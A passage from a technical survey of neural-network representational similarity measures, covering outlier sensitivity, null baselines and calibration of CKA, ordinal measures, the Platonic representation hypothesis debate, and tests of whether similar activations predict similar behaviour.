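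The Procrustes distance is less sensitive to this kind of change. The corresponding similarity is the nuclear norm of XᵀY divided by the product of the Frobenius norms of X and Y. When 1% of 10,000 rows move by 4.5 typical lengths, as in the earlier example, CKA falls to 0.71, but the Procrustes similarity is still 0.91 because it does not square the singular values. If a single row moves far enough, though, the Procrustes similarity falls to about 0.01.

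### Dominant examples in trained networks

The same problem arises naturally in large image networks. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) found that the CKA maps of very wide or deep networks contain large blocks, in which many consecutive layers are highly similar. The blocks suggested that these layers changed the representation very little. But when the same architecture was trained again from different starting weights, the new network also had a block, and its representations had little in common with those in the first network's block.

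Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the blocks to a small number of images. Within a block, most of the variance lies along the first principal component, so linear CKA approaches the squared cosine between the two layers' first components. A few images had values along this component that were orders of magnitude above the median, and they determined its direction. The component stayed nearly the same from layer to layer.

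The dominant images shared simple visual features. In one 164-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 they had blue backgrounds, and in another run of the same architecture they had white ones. Plain images in the matching colour produced even larger activations in each network, but plain images in the other colour did not. The blocks differed between runs because each network reacted strongly to different images.

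Nguyen and colleagues then removed the most dominant images and recomputed CKA without changing the networks. Removing 10% of the images eliminated the blocks in all three runs of the 164-layer network, and in one run removing 1% was enough. A small minority of the test images had therefore determined a pattern that seemed to describe the whole network.

The blocks were not necessary for good performance. Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty during training whenever the first component explained more than 20% of a layer's variance. This removed the blocks, and accuracy was slightly higher in every configuration they report. In a 224-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 74.0% to 75.2%. They caution that the penalty may have improved accuracy for reasons other than removing the blocks.

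They also compared linear, cosine and Gaussian kernels. In the linear Gram matrix, the dominant images are extremely similar to one another and outweigh everything else. A cosine kernel removes the effect of their large norms, but they still form a distinct group because they point in similar directions. With a Gaussian kernel, they are dissimilar even from one another because their different norms put them far apart. Maps from different kernels therefore differed for large networks, but looked much more alike without the dominant images.

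### Measures that use only the order of distances

Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, propose using only the order of distances. Their Triplet Similarity Index (TSI) checks whether the first of three inputs is closer to the second or to the third in each network. The score is the share of triplets for which the result is the same in both networks. The Quadruplet Similarity Index (QSI) does the same for two separate pairs of inputs, checking which pair is closer together. If ties are rare, unrelated representations score about 0.5 on both indices.

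An outlier can affect TSI only through the triplets that include it. If 2% of 1,000 rows move, about 94% of all triplets contain only unmoved rows, so TSI between the original and the altered copy cannot fall below 0.94, however far the rows move. This lower bound drops quickly as more rows move, because only an eighth of the triplets are unaffected when half the rows move.

Soares and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random points in 50 dimensions and on a vision transformer's activations for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They moved 2% of the points progressively farther in random directions. CKA eventually fell to nearly 0 in both cases, while TSI and QSI stayed close to their guaranteed minimum. SVCCA and PWCCA declined less than CKA.

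CKNNA and the overlap between nearest neighbours also fell to nearly 0, which is surprising for measures of local structure. Soares and colleagues explain that these measures chose neighbours by dot product. A point with a very large norm has a large dot product with many others, so it counts as their neighbour even when it is far away. The failure therefore comes from how these measures define closeness, and doesn't show that all neighbour-based measures are sensitive to outliers.

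The drawback of this robustness is that TSI and QSI ignore the sizes of the distances. Suppose one neuron outputs 0, 1, 3 and 7 for four inputs, and a neuron in another network outputs 0, 1, 3 and 100. The distances between outputs have the same order in both networks, so TSI and QSI are 1. CKA is 0.86, because the last input is relatively much further away in the second network. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves more generally that even when all distances have the same order in two representations, CKA still depends on the function that turns one set of distances into the other.

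Soares and colleagues reply that keeping only the order of the distances loses little when there are many inputs. Under suitable conditions, that order determines a representation up to rotation and uniform scaling as the number of points grows. This argument is weaker when the data form separate clusters, because a wide gap between clusters can widen without changing the order. Whether to use an ordinal measure depends on whether the width of that gap matters for the research question.

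### Very large coordinates in language models

In many language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream have far larger values than the rest, which makes the activations hard to store at low precision. QuaRot rotates the activations to spread these large values over many coordinates. This doesn't reduce their effect on CKA, Gaussian MMD or Euclidean distance, because a rotation preserves all distances and inner products.

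Nguyen and colleagues studied only image networks and say that language models need further investigation. Based on the formulas, we expect the effect of a large coordinate to depend on whether that coordinate varies.

A large value that is the same for every input cancels in Euclidean distances, and centring removes it from CKA, but it can dominate any measure that uses uncentred inner products. The two datasets in the previous section that each activated a different neuron had a second-moment alignment of 0. Adding a third neuron that outputs 10 for every text in both datasets raises the alignment to 0.999. Cosine similarity has the same weakness. The rows (1,0) and (−1,0) have a cosine of −1, which rises to 0.98 when this third neuron is added.

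A large coordinate that varies between inputs affects the other measures as well. Suppose 1,000 neurons have a standard deviation of 1 and one more has a standard deviation of 100. That neuron accounts for about 91% of the average squared distance between inputs, and the layer's participation ratio is only 1.2. The median rule sets the bandwidth mainly according to this neuron, so the others have little effect on MMD. If the neuron is large only for certain tokens, such as the first token of each text, those tokens have the same effect as the dominant images, and CKA mainly reflects whether both networks separate them from the other tokens.

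### What each correction discards

Researchers can reduce these effects by transforming the activations before comparing them. The table gives the linear CKA between X and four altered copies after three common corrections. X keeps its shape under all three corrections.

| Copy compared with X | No correction | Rows scaled to length 1 | Neurons standardised | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron tripled | 0.78 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
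| First neuron tripled, then rotated by 45 degrees | 0.78 | 1 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Row 1 moved to (10,0) | 0.55 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Shifted by (5,0) | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |

**Scaling each row to length 1** limits the influence of any single input and turns the moved row (10,0) back into (1,0). It discards the length of every activation vector, which may carry information such as how strongly the network responds to an input. It can also merge different inputs if the data are off-centre. In the shifted copy, (6,0) and (4,0) both become (1,0), which is why CKA falls to 0.71. Centring first avoids this, but a large outlier shifts the mean. Scaling also doesn't solve the problem of dominant images, as the results with the cosine kernel show.

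**Standardising the neurons** subtracts each neuron's mean and divides by its standard deviation. This prevents a high-variance neuron from dominating the score, but it discards the differences in variance between neurons, so a nearly silent neuron counts as much as a very active one. The result also depends on the axes. If we rotate the stretched copy by 45 degrees, both neurons have the same variance and standardising no longer changes their relative scale, so CKA with standardised neurons is not invariant to rotation.

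**Whitening** gives all principal directions equal variance, which discards their relative strength and can amplify noise in the weakest ones. After whitening, CKA ignores every invertible linear map. Kornblith and colleagues object that a measure with this invariance cannot distinguish layers that have at least as many neurons as there are input examples. Davari and colleagues reply that the objection does not apply to narrower layers, where they see no reason to reject the invariance altogether.

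**Removing the top components** deletes the directions with the most variance. Nguyen and colleagues found that removing the first component before computing CKA substantially weakened the blocks. However, the largest components may contain a real and widely shared pattern, as they did in Kornblith and colleagues' smaller networks. The score can also depend on how many components the researcher removes.

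In unpaired comparisons, both datasets need the same transformation, with the same means, standard deviations and directions, because standardising X, 3X and the shifted copy separately would make all three identical. Scaling rows to length 1 applies the same rule to every row, but it still makes X and 3X identical.

Another option is to leave the activations unchanged and compute the score with and without the inputs whose activations have the largest norms. In a paired comparison, the researcher must remove the same inputs from both matrices. This discards no information about the remaining inputs, and a large change shows that the original score depended heavily on a few examples.

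## How sample size, layer width and layer search distort the scores

A measure's null baseline is the average score it gives when there is no difference or relationship to find. For two datasets, it is the average distance between samples from the same distribution, and for two networks, it is the average similarity between independent activations. Two random halves of one dataset almost always have a positive centroid distance, and two unrelated networks almost always have a positive CKA, so the baseline makes datasets look more different and networks look more similar than they are.

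### Centroid distance between samples of the same data

Suppose two samples with m and n rows come from one distribution with covariance matrix Σ. The average of m rows misses the true mean by a random error with an expected squared length of tr(Σ)/m, where tr(Σ) is the sum of the neurons' variances. The errors of the two averages are independent, so their expected squared lengths add up:

expected squared centroid distance = tr(Σ)(1/m + 1/n)

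If two samples of 100 rows come from the same dataset, and each of 4,096 neurons has variance 1, the expected squared distance between the sample centroids is 4,096 × 0.02 ≈ 82, which corresponds to a distance of about 9. A real difference can easily be smaller. If every neuron's average differs by 0.1 standard deviations between two datasets, the true distance between their centroids is only 6.4.

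The baseline also makes larger candidate sets look closer when a team compares several training sets with one target. With 200 target rows and candidates from the same distribution as the target, the typical distance is 7.8 for a candidate of 100 rows and 5.0 for one of 1,000 rows. The larger set looks closer only because its average is more precise.

The unbiased MMD with the linear kernel solves this problem by subtracting an estimate of the baseline from the squared distance. If there is no real difference, its average is 0 and its standard deviation in the first example is about 1.8. The shift of 0.1 standard deviations per neuron raises the average to 41, which is easy to detect. The noise is larger when the neurons are correlated. If the same total variance is concentrated in about 50 directions, the standard deviation rises to about 16.

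### MMD in wide layers

The biased estimate of Gaussian MMD² has a positive baseline because it also compares each row with itself. In a wide layer with independent neurons, almost all pairs of rows are about equally far apart. With the median distance as the bandwidth, the kernel value for two different rows is therefore close to exp(−½) = 0.61 at any width. For 100 rows per dataset, the baseline is (2/100)(1 − 0.61) = 0.008, which is larger than the true MMD² of 0.003 for the shift of 0.1 standard deviations. The unbiased estimate has a baseline of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.00013, so it detects this shift as easily as the linear version.

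MMD is much less powerful when a difference affects only a small part of a wide layer. If only one neuron's mean shifts, by one standard deviation, the true squared centroid distance is 1 whatever the layer's width. With 100 rows per dataset, the noise in the unbiased estimate has a standard deviation of 0.09 for a layer of 10 neurons but 1.8 for a layer of 4,096. In the wide layer, it would take about 540 rows per dataset for the squared distance to reach three times the noise's standard deviation. The Gaussian kernel loses power in the same way, because at this bandwidth it behaves almost like the linear kernel.

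Differences that leave the averages unchanged are even harder to detect. Suppose the 4,096 neurons are independent in one dataset, while in the other each neuron has a correlation of 0.5 with one partner. The true Gaussian MMD² is then about 0.000005, and each dataset needs roughly 8,700 rows for that value to be three times the noise. As the layer gets wider, the estimate does not become less precise, but the value to be detected gets smaller.

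### CKA between unrelated representations

Two unrelated networks, each with 4,096 independent Gaussian neurons of variance 1, have a CKA of about 0.80 when both are run on 1,000 inputs. In each linear Gram matrix, an input's kernel value with itself is about 4,096, while its value with any other input is typically about 64 in size, with a random sign. The 1,000 diagonal entries therefore make up 80% of the matrix's sum of squares. These large entries match across the two matrices, while the products of the other entries roughly cancel.

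In general, if r is the participation ratio of both layers and n is the number of inputs, the null baseline of linear CKA is approximately

r / (n + r)

If two unrelated representations have different participation ratios, r_A and r_B, their expected CKA score over n inputs is 1/√((1 + n/r_A)(1 + n/r_B)). *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) gives this formula for random matrices with independent entries, where the participation ratio is the number of neurons.

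| Inputs | Participation ratio 20 | Participation ratio 200 | Participation ratio 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.29 |

Real activations usually have lower baselines than random matrices of the same width because their neurons are correlated and a few directions account for much of the variance. A layer with 4,096 neurons and a participation ratio of 20 has the same baseline as one with 20 independent neurons. But a low baseline does not make a score informative, since a layer dominated by a single high-variance neuron also has a baseline near 0.

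There is also an exact result for any two activation matrices. *From Plato to Aristotle* proves that the average CKA over all possible ways of pairing the rows is

√(r̂_A r̂_B) / (n − 1)

where r̂ is the participation ratio of the centred activations in the sample itself. This is lower than r when inputs are few. For 4,096 independent neurons and 1,000 inputs it is about 804, and 804/999 is again 0.80. The running example X has a participation ratio of 2 and four rows, so the baseline is 2/3. This agrees with the earlier count of its 24 row orders, in which 8 gave a CKA of 1 and 16 gave 0.5.

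### Shuffling membership and shuffling pairs

A permutation test shows whether a score is higher than chance would explain. The researcher computes the score, shuffles the data in a way that should not matter if there is nothing to find, and recomputes it many times. With K shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1)

To test with MMD whether two datasets have the same distribution, the researcher pools their rows and randomly divides them into two groups of the original sizes. To test with CKA whether two networks' activations are independent, the researcher keeps the two matrices separate and shuffles the rows of one.

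The MMD test can be significant when the CKA test on the same data is not. There are 35 ways to divide the eight rows of X and 3X into two groups of four, and the original division gives the highest Gaussian MMD (with σ = 1.41), so the exact p-value is 1/35, or about 0.03. The CKA between X and 3X is 1, the highest possible value, but 8 of the 24 row orders give that value, so the p-value is 1/3. With only four inputs, even a perfect CKA is weak evidence that two networks are related.

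Biased and unbiased MMD give the same result in this kind of test if the datasets are the same size and the kernel is Gaussian, because both estimates rank the divisions in the same order. The choice matters when a researcher compares the values themselves, especially across datasets of different sizes.

Both tests assume that the rows are interchangeable, but tokens from the same text are not. Shuffling them individually makes chance scores look less variable than they are, so the researcher should instead move whole texts between datasets or match them with other texts of the same length.

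### Debiased and minibatch CKA

Debiased CKA uses the unbiased estimator of HSIC, which removes the effect of the matching diagonals. *From Plato to Aristotle* proves that, over all pairings of the rows, the debiased score has a mean of exactly 0 and a standard deviation of √(2/(n(n−3))) for n inputs, whatever the layer width. The standard deviation is 0.014 for 100 inputs and 0.0014 for 1,000.

Of the 24 row orders in the running example, 8 give a debiased CKA of 1 and 16 give −0.5, so the average is 0. The estimator by Lange and colleagues gives 1 for 8 orders and 0 for the rest, so it still has a baseline of 0.33. Cloos and colleagues note that the bias of this estimator shrinks as the inverse square of the number of inputs, while the standard estimator's bias shrinks only as the inverse.

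Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe tested debiased CKA on random matrices and brain recordings in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. They compared a 1,024 × 1,024 random matrix with others that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Standard CKA rose steadily with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed near 0. The formula for random matrices gives standard CKA values from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range. The score would approach 1 if both matrices became wider.

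The brain comparison used two image networks and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records activity in small volumes of the brain called voxels. Three people had seen 720 images, and the first visual area, V1, contained about 1,000 voxels per person. Standard CKA gave high similarity scores between the networks and random numbers of the same size as the brain data. It scored the real recordings only slightly higher than the same recordings with the images shuffled. Debiased CKA was about 0 for random and shuffled data and slightly positive for the real pairing. It also showed the expected match between early visual areas and early network layers, which standard CKA had obscured.

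With magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head, debiased CKA was about 0 even for the real pairing. Standard CKA was well above 0, but no higher than it was for shuffled data.

The exact baseline explains the scores for shuffled data and random numbers more simply than Murphy and colleagues' suggestion that standard CKA responds partly to a general structure shared by all fMRI recordings. Shuffling the rows of a matrix does not change its participation ratio, so the shuffled score stays at the baseline. Random numbers have a higher participation ratio than real recordings of the same size, so they scored even higher than the shuffled data.

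Minibatch CKA makes the calculation feasible when the Gram matrices are too large for memory. For 10,000 inputs, a full Gram matrix has 100 million entries, while one for a batch of 256 has about 66,000. The researcher splits the inputs into batches and computes three unbiased HSIC values for each batch: the first network with the second, and each network with itself. The researcher then averages each value over the batches and divides the first average by the square root of the product of the other two. Nguyen and colleagues used this method for the CKA maps in which they found large blocks of similar layers.

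Averaging standard CKA scores over batches does not work, because the baseline depends on batch size. With a participation ratio of 200, the baseline is 0.44 for batches of 256, however many batches there are, compared with 0.02 for all 10,000 inputs at once. Averaging the unbiased HSIC values brings the baseline to about 0, but it adds some noise because it never compares inputs in different batches. For 39 batches of 256, the standard deviation for unrelated networks is about 0.0009 instead of 0.00014.

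### When only some neurons are recorded

Debiased CKA corrects for a small number of inputs but not for a small number of neurons. This matters most for brain recordings, where electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of the cells in an area, and for studies that keep a random subset of a layer's neurons to save memory. Chun and colleagues show that debiased CKA is then too low by a factor of approximately

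1 / √((1 + (r_A − 1)/q_A)(1 + (r_B − 1)/q_B))

where q is the number of sampled neurons and r is the participation ratio of the full population. If two populations are perfectly aligned with a participation ratio of 300, and a researcher records 200 neurons from each, debiased CKA will be about 0.40 instead of 1. Too few inputs therefore raise standard CKA, while too few neurons lower debiased CKA.

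The bias again comes from pairing items with themselves. The denominator of CKA uses HSIC to compare a population with itself, so each sampled neuron is also paired with itself, which makes the denominator too large. Chun and colleagues leave out these terms as well in their estimator. They point out that debiased CKA gives 0 for random matrices because it corrects for the number of inputs, so this result does not show that it is insensitive to the number of neurons.

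They tested the estimator on recordings from two monkeys, with about 1,000 electrodes in each animal across three visual areas. When they split the electrodes of one area into two groups, the true CKA between the groups should have been 1 on average. Standard and debiased CKA were both far too low and depended on the number of electrodes, while the new estimator was close to 1 even with few electrodes. Between the two animals, it gave about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for the intermediate area V4 and 0.3 for IT, the latest stage of the three. The new estimator still has a small bias, because it divides one unbiased estimate by the square root of others.

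Chun and colleagues also compared pairs of object categories within one brain area. They treated neurons as the matching rows and images as the columns, because the neurons were the same for both categories but the images did not correspond. The same situation arises when comparing two datasets in one language model. In V1, the new estimator gave values near 1 for every pair of categories, which suggests that V1 does not separate them. Debiased CKA gave much lower values, which would have suggested that V1 does separate them.

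### Width, layer search and calibration

Width inflates CKA between partly similar networks as well as unrelated ones. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves this for representations that mix a shared signal with independent noise. If the shared signal accounts for half of each neuron's variance, the true CKA is 0.25. But with 4,096 independent neurons and 1,000 inputs, standard CKA is about 0.85, and it approaches 1 as the layers get wider.

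They also studied the effect of searching for the best match between two models. Researchers often don't know which layers correspond, so they compute CKA for every pair of layers and report the highest value. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores is above average even if the models are unrelated. Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected excess is at most proportional to

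σ√(log M)

where M is the number of layer pairs and σ measures the spread of the chance scores. In simulations with unrelated random layers, the highest CKA was larger for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

With a moderately large number of inputs, random fluctuation alone raises the highest score only slightly. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.0014, the highest of 1,024 would be about 0.005 above the average. A search can distort the results more when layers have very different participation ratios. If some pairs have a baseline of 0.02 and others 0.6, the highest score may simply belong to the pair with the highest baseline.

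Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a calibration procedure based on shuffled pairs:

1. Compute the real score s.
2. Shuffle the rows of one matrix and recompute the score, typically 200 times.
3. Find the threshold τ that only about 5% of all these scores exceed.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

The procedure keeps a perfect score at 1 and sets ordinary chance scores to 0. In the example with a true CKA of 0.25, s is about 0.853 and τ is about 0.804, so the calibrated score is 0.049/0.196 = 0.25. If the researcher reports the highest score over all layer pairs, each shuffle must apply the same new order to every layer of one model, and step 2 must record the highest score in the whole shuffled table. Gröger and colleagues show that calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum still inflates the reported score.

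In simulations, at most 5% of unrelated pairs had a calibrated score above 0. Calibrated CKA was close to debiased CKA, but calibration also works for measures with no known debiasing formula. Chun and colleagues' estimator stayed near its maximum at every width when there was a real signal. Gröger and colleagues explain that the estimator corrects for dependence between neurons, which their simulated data did not contain.

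Across real image networks of different widths, all given the same 1,024 images, τ increased with the total width of the two layers, with a correlation of 0.88. This is good evidence that the inflation also occurs outside simulations.

### Do large models converge to one representation?

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks have different training data and objectives. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that what people perceive reflects a deeper reality. An important piece of evidence was that the better a language model is, the more its representations of captions resemble vision models' representations of the matching images.

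Larger models tend to be wider and deeper, so an uncorrected score could rise with size even if the representations do not converge. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia, using 12 language models and 17 vision models. For each of the 204 pairs of models, they took the highest score over all pairs of layers. Layer widths ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs.

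Neighbour overlap is the share of an input's k nearest neighbours in one model that are also among its k nearest neighbours in the other. If the models are unrelated, the expected overlap for n inputs is k/(n−1), because each of the other n−1 inputs is equally likely to be a neighbour. For k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.01, regardless of layer width.

The table gives the correlation between each score and the language model's capability. Gröger and colleagues used only four of the vision models for the Procrustes similarity.

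| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Calibration greatly weakened the increase in similarity with model capability for CKA and other measures that use all distances, but hardly changed it for measures that use only near neighbours. After calibration, all 204 pairs of vision and language models were still significantly more similar than chance on both kinds of measure.

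Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, which is that models converge on which inputs are near which others, but not on the distances between them. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because two models with the same distances must have the same neighbours, but not the reverse. They found a similar pattern for video and language, although neighbour overlap increased with language-model capability only for the two largest video models.

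Their evidence that local distances do not converge is less convincing. They used Gaussian CKA with a small bandwidth and found no similarity after calibration. As in the test by Davari and colleagues, a very small bandwidth can make every Gram matrix nearly the identity matrix. Shuffling then hardly changes the score, so the calibrated value would be near 0 even for models with very similar local distances.

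Neighbour overlap also depends on how researchers represent the activations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) measured it before and after passing activations through sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features. On random samples of 1,000 inputs, the overlap was typically higher for the sparse features, especially between vision and language models.

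### Why CKA and neighbour overlap can disagree

*From Plato to Aristotle*, a theoretical reply from October 2026, argues that the loss of the CKA trend does not settle whether models converge globally. CKA and neighbour overlap can disagree even when width and sample size cause no problems, because they respond to different changes in the distances between inputs.

Suppose the distances in one model are an increasing function φ of those in the other, plus random noise. As the comparison with ordinal measures showed, φ alone can lower CKA without changing which inputs are neighbours. The noise has a different effect. For large samples, the paper proves that

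CKA ≈ (CKA with φ alone) / √(1 + σ²/ς²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and ς is the overall spread of the distances after applying φ (both use squared distances). Noise a tenth as large as the spread therefore lowers CKA by only 0.5%. It can still change many neighbours if an input's tenth and eleventh nearest neighbours are almost equally far away. High neighbour overlap can thus occur with low CKA, and high CKA with low neighbour overlap.

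Different training objectives can produce such a function. In a simplified mathematical model, the paper proves that two common contrastive objectives, which train a network to place related inputs close together, give distances that differ in size but have the same order. However, this does not seem to explain the differences between real vision and language models. In 136 pairs, a straight-line fit left some difference in distances, and allowing any increasing function explained almost none of it (a median of about 0.1% or less). Most of the remaining disagreement was therefore closer to noise than to a consistent stretching of the distances.

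The paper's other objection is that the threshold for calibrating the highest score depends mainly on the layer pair with the highest baseline, which need not be the pair with the highest similarity. Suppose a small model has a highest CKA of 0.40 and a highest baseline of 0.10, while a larger model has 0.45 and 0.25. Calibration gives 0.33 for the small model and 0.27 for the larger one, which reverses their order. If the larger model's most similar layer pair has a baseline of only 0.12, calibrating that pair alone would give 0.38 and keep the original order.

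To test this on real models, the study measured the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size in four model families and averaged it over 17 vision models.

| Language-model family | Highest CKA, uncalibrated | Highest CKA, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the highest baseline grew at least as fast as the uncalibrated score. In Pythia, the score grew much faster than the threshold, and the trend remained after calibration. With a fixed middle or final layer instead, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four families.

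This is a serious objection, but the evidence for it has limits. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, so a perfect ordering would occur by chance one time in six. For LLaMA-1, calibrating every layer pair before taking the maximum also reversed the trend, contrary to the prediction in *From Plato to Aristotle*. Gröger and colleagues found that calibration removed the trend in debiased CKA, whereas in *From Plato to Aristotle* it changed that trend by no more than 0.06 in any family. Part of this difference may arise because Gröger and colleagues correlated scores with capability across all language models together, while *From Plato to Aristotle* correlated them with size within each family.

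Neighbour overlap also depends on sample size. If k stays at 10 while the number of inputs grows, each input's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so the measure tests agreement on finer distinctions. With 256 photographs and captions, the median overlap between vision and language models was 0.091, but with 16,384 it was 0.0085. The chance level fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the overlap rose from about twice the chance level to about 14 times. Scores were much more stable when k grew in proportion to the number of inputs.

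Preprocessing can also change how both measures trend with model size. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activation values before scaling each vector to length 1. With clipping, the correlation with model size in the middle layers of BLOOMZ was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap, after subtracting the average shuffled score. Without clipping, the correlations were −1.00 and −0.92.

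## Whether similar activations mean similar behaviour

Researchers often compare activations to find out whether two networks behave alike. They infer from a high similarity score between two representations that models built on them will give similar answers.

Two networks can have the same activations at one layer and behave differently, because their later layers can turn those activations into different outputs. Suppose both networks produce the matrix X, but one outputs "yes" when its first neuron is positive and the other when its second neuron is positive. The CKA between their activations is 1, but their outputs differ on two of the four inputs. To separate a representation from what later layers do with it, researchers often train a new probe on each representation and compare the probes.

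A measure can err by giving a high similarity score to networks that behave differently, or a low one to networks that behave alike. Only the first error directly contradicts the inference that similar activations mean similar behaviour. The second matters when researchers take a low similarity score as evidence that two networks behave differently.

### Testing measures against accuracy

Ding and colleagues proposed that a measure should respond to changes that affect behaviour and ignore changes that do not. Their test has four steps:

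1. Collect representations that differ in some respect, such as the layer or the random starting weights.
2. Take the one with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference.
3. For each of the others, compute its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy.
4. Report the rank correlation between the distances and the accuracy differences.

They compared linear CKA, the Procrustes distance and projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA). They did not expect correlations between distance and accuracy to be close to 1, because a distance reflects every difference between two representations, while an accuracy score measures only one ability.

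Before running this test, they tried two simpler ones on BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 768 neurons. The first compared two networks, A and B, that differed only in their random starting weights. According to PWCCA, layer 7 of A was further from layer 7 of B than from any other layer of A. CKA did better, placing layer 7 of A closer to layer 7 of B than to layers 4 and 10 of A. The Procrustes distance could separate layers only when they were four or five apart.

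In the second test, they deleted the smallest principal components of BERT's last layer until the distance from the original exceeded the typical distance between two separately trained networks. They also tracked how accurately a probe could still tell positive from negative film reviews. It was 80% accurate before any deletion, and guessing would give 50%.

| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
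|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA reacted last because it depends on the fourth powers of the singular values. If σᵢ are the singular values of the centred activation matrix, then after the deletion

CKA with the original = √(Σ σᵢ⁴ over kept components / Σ σᵢ⁴ over all components)

The corresponding Procrustes similarity has the same form with σᵢ² in place of σᵢ⁴, so it equals the square root of the share of variance that remains. Suppose a layer has one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1. Deleting the 99 small components removes about half the variance, which lowers the Procrustes similarity to 0.71 but CKA only to 0.995. CKA would therefore barely change even if a probe needed the deleted components.

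The table shows the rank correlations from the full test, averaged over layers in the rows that use a single layer at a time.

| What varied | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: starting weights and layer | Probe, question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT: starting weights and layer | Probe, sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT: starting weights and deleted components | Probe, sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
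| BERT: fine-tuning run | Accuracy on HANS | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Smaller BERT: pre-training and fine-tuning run | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Smaller BERT: pre-training and fine-tuning run | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Image network: starting weights and layer | Probe, CIFAR-100 | 0.49 | 0.51 | not computed |
| Image network: starting weights and layer | Probe, house numbers | 0.36 | 0.37 | not computed |
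| Image network: starting weights | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | not computed |

The high correlations in the first two rows are less impressive than they look. Depth strongly affects both activations and probe accuracy, so any measure that increases with the number of layers between two representations will show a high correlation.

The HANS result is better evidence. HANS contains sentence pairs that mislead models that rely on shared words to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The 100 BERT models differed only in the fine-tuning run, but their accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Ding and colleagues computed the distances on ordinary sentences, so the activations on those sentences contained some information about how the models would behave on unfamiliar ones. The result also complicates the first simple test, which counted any reaction to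 random variation as a flaw, because some of that variation affects behaviour. PWCCA tracked this variation best.

Ding and colleagues present the antonym, numerical and corrupted-image tests as a challenge set on which no measure does better than chance. The evidence for this is clearest for numerical reasoning, where the correlations were not statistically significant at most layers. The antonym correlations of 0.20 to 0.24 are weak but may not be zero. Ding and colleagues suggest that the results may be weak because accuracy varied too little in these tests, or because it is harder to account for differences in pre-training and fine-tuning at the same time.

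### Testing more measures and finer behaviour

The ReSi benchmark extends this kind of evaluation to many more measures, with six tests on graph, language and image networks. Klabunde and colleagues present it as a guide to choosing a measure for a particular domain, architecture or application. However, they did not explore how preprocessing or the settings of each measure, such as a kernel's bandwidth, affect the results. These choices can matter, since rescaling alone greatly changed how well a Procrustes measure tracked outputs in the same benchmark. The benchmark also does not compare networks across types of input, so it does not show which measure suits comparisons between vision and language models.

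Accuracy is a crude description of behaviour, because two classifiers that are each right on 80% of images may be right on the same images, or may have only 60% of images that both get right. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, therefore compared individual predictions. They took activations from 19 image models, mostly from the last layer before the output, and trained a linear classifier on each model's activations for each of 20 datasets. They then compared the classifiers in nine ways, including by their output scores, the classes they confused and the images they got right.

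One of the nine is Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two classifiers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of images. An observed agreement of 84% therefore gives a κ of only 0.5.

For each dataset, Bo and colleagues correlated the similarities between models' activations with the similarities between their behaviour. The table gives the average over datasets.

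| Measure | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| Representational similarity analysis | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

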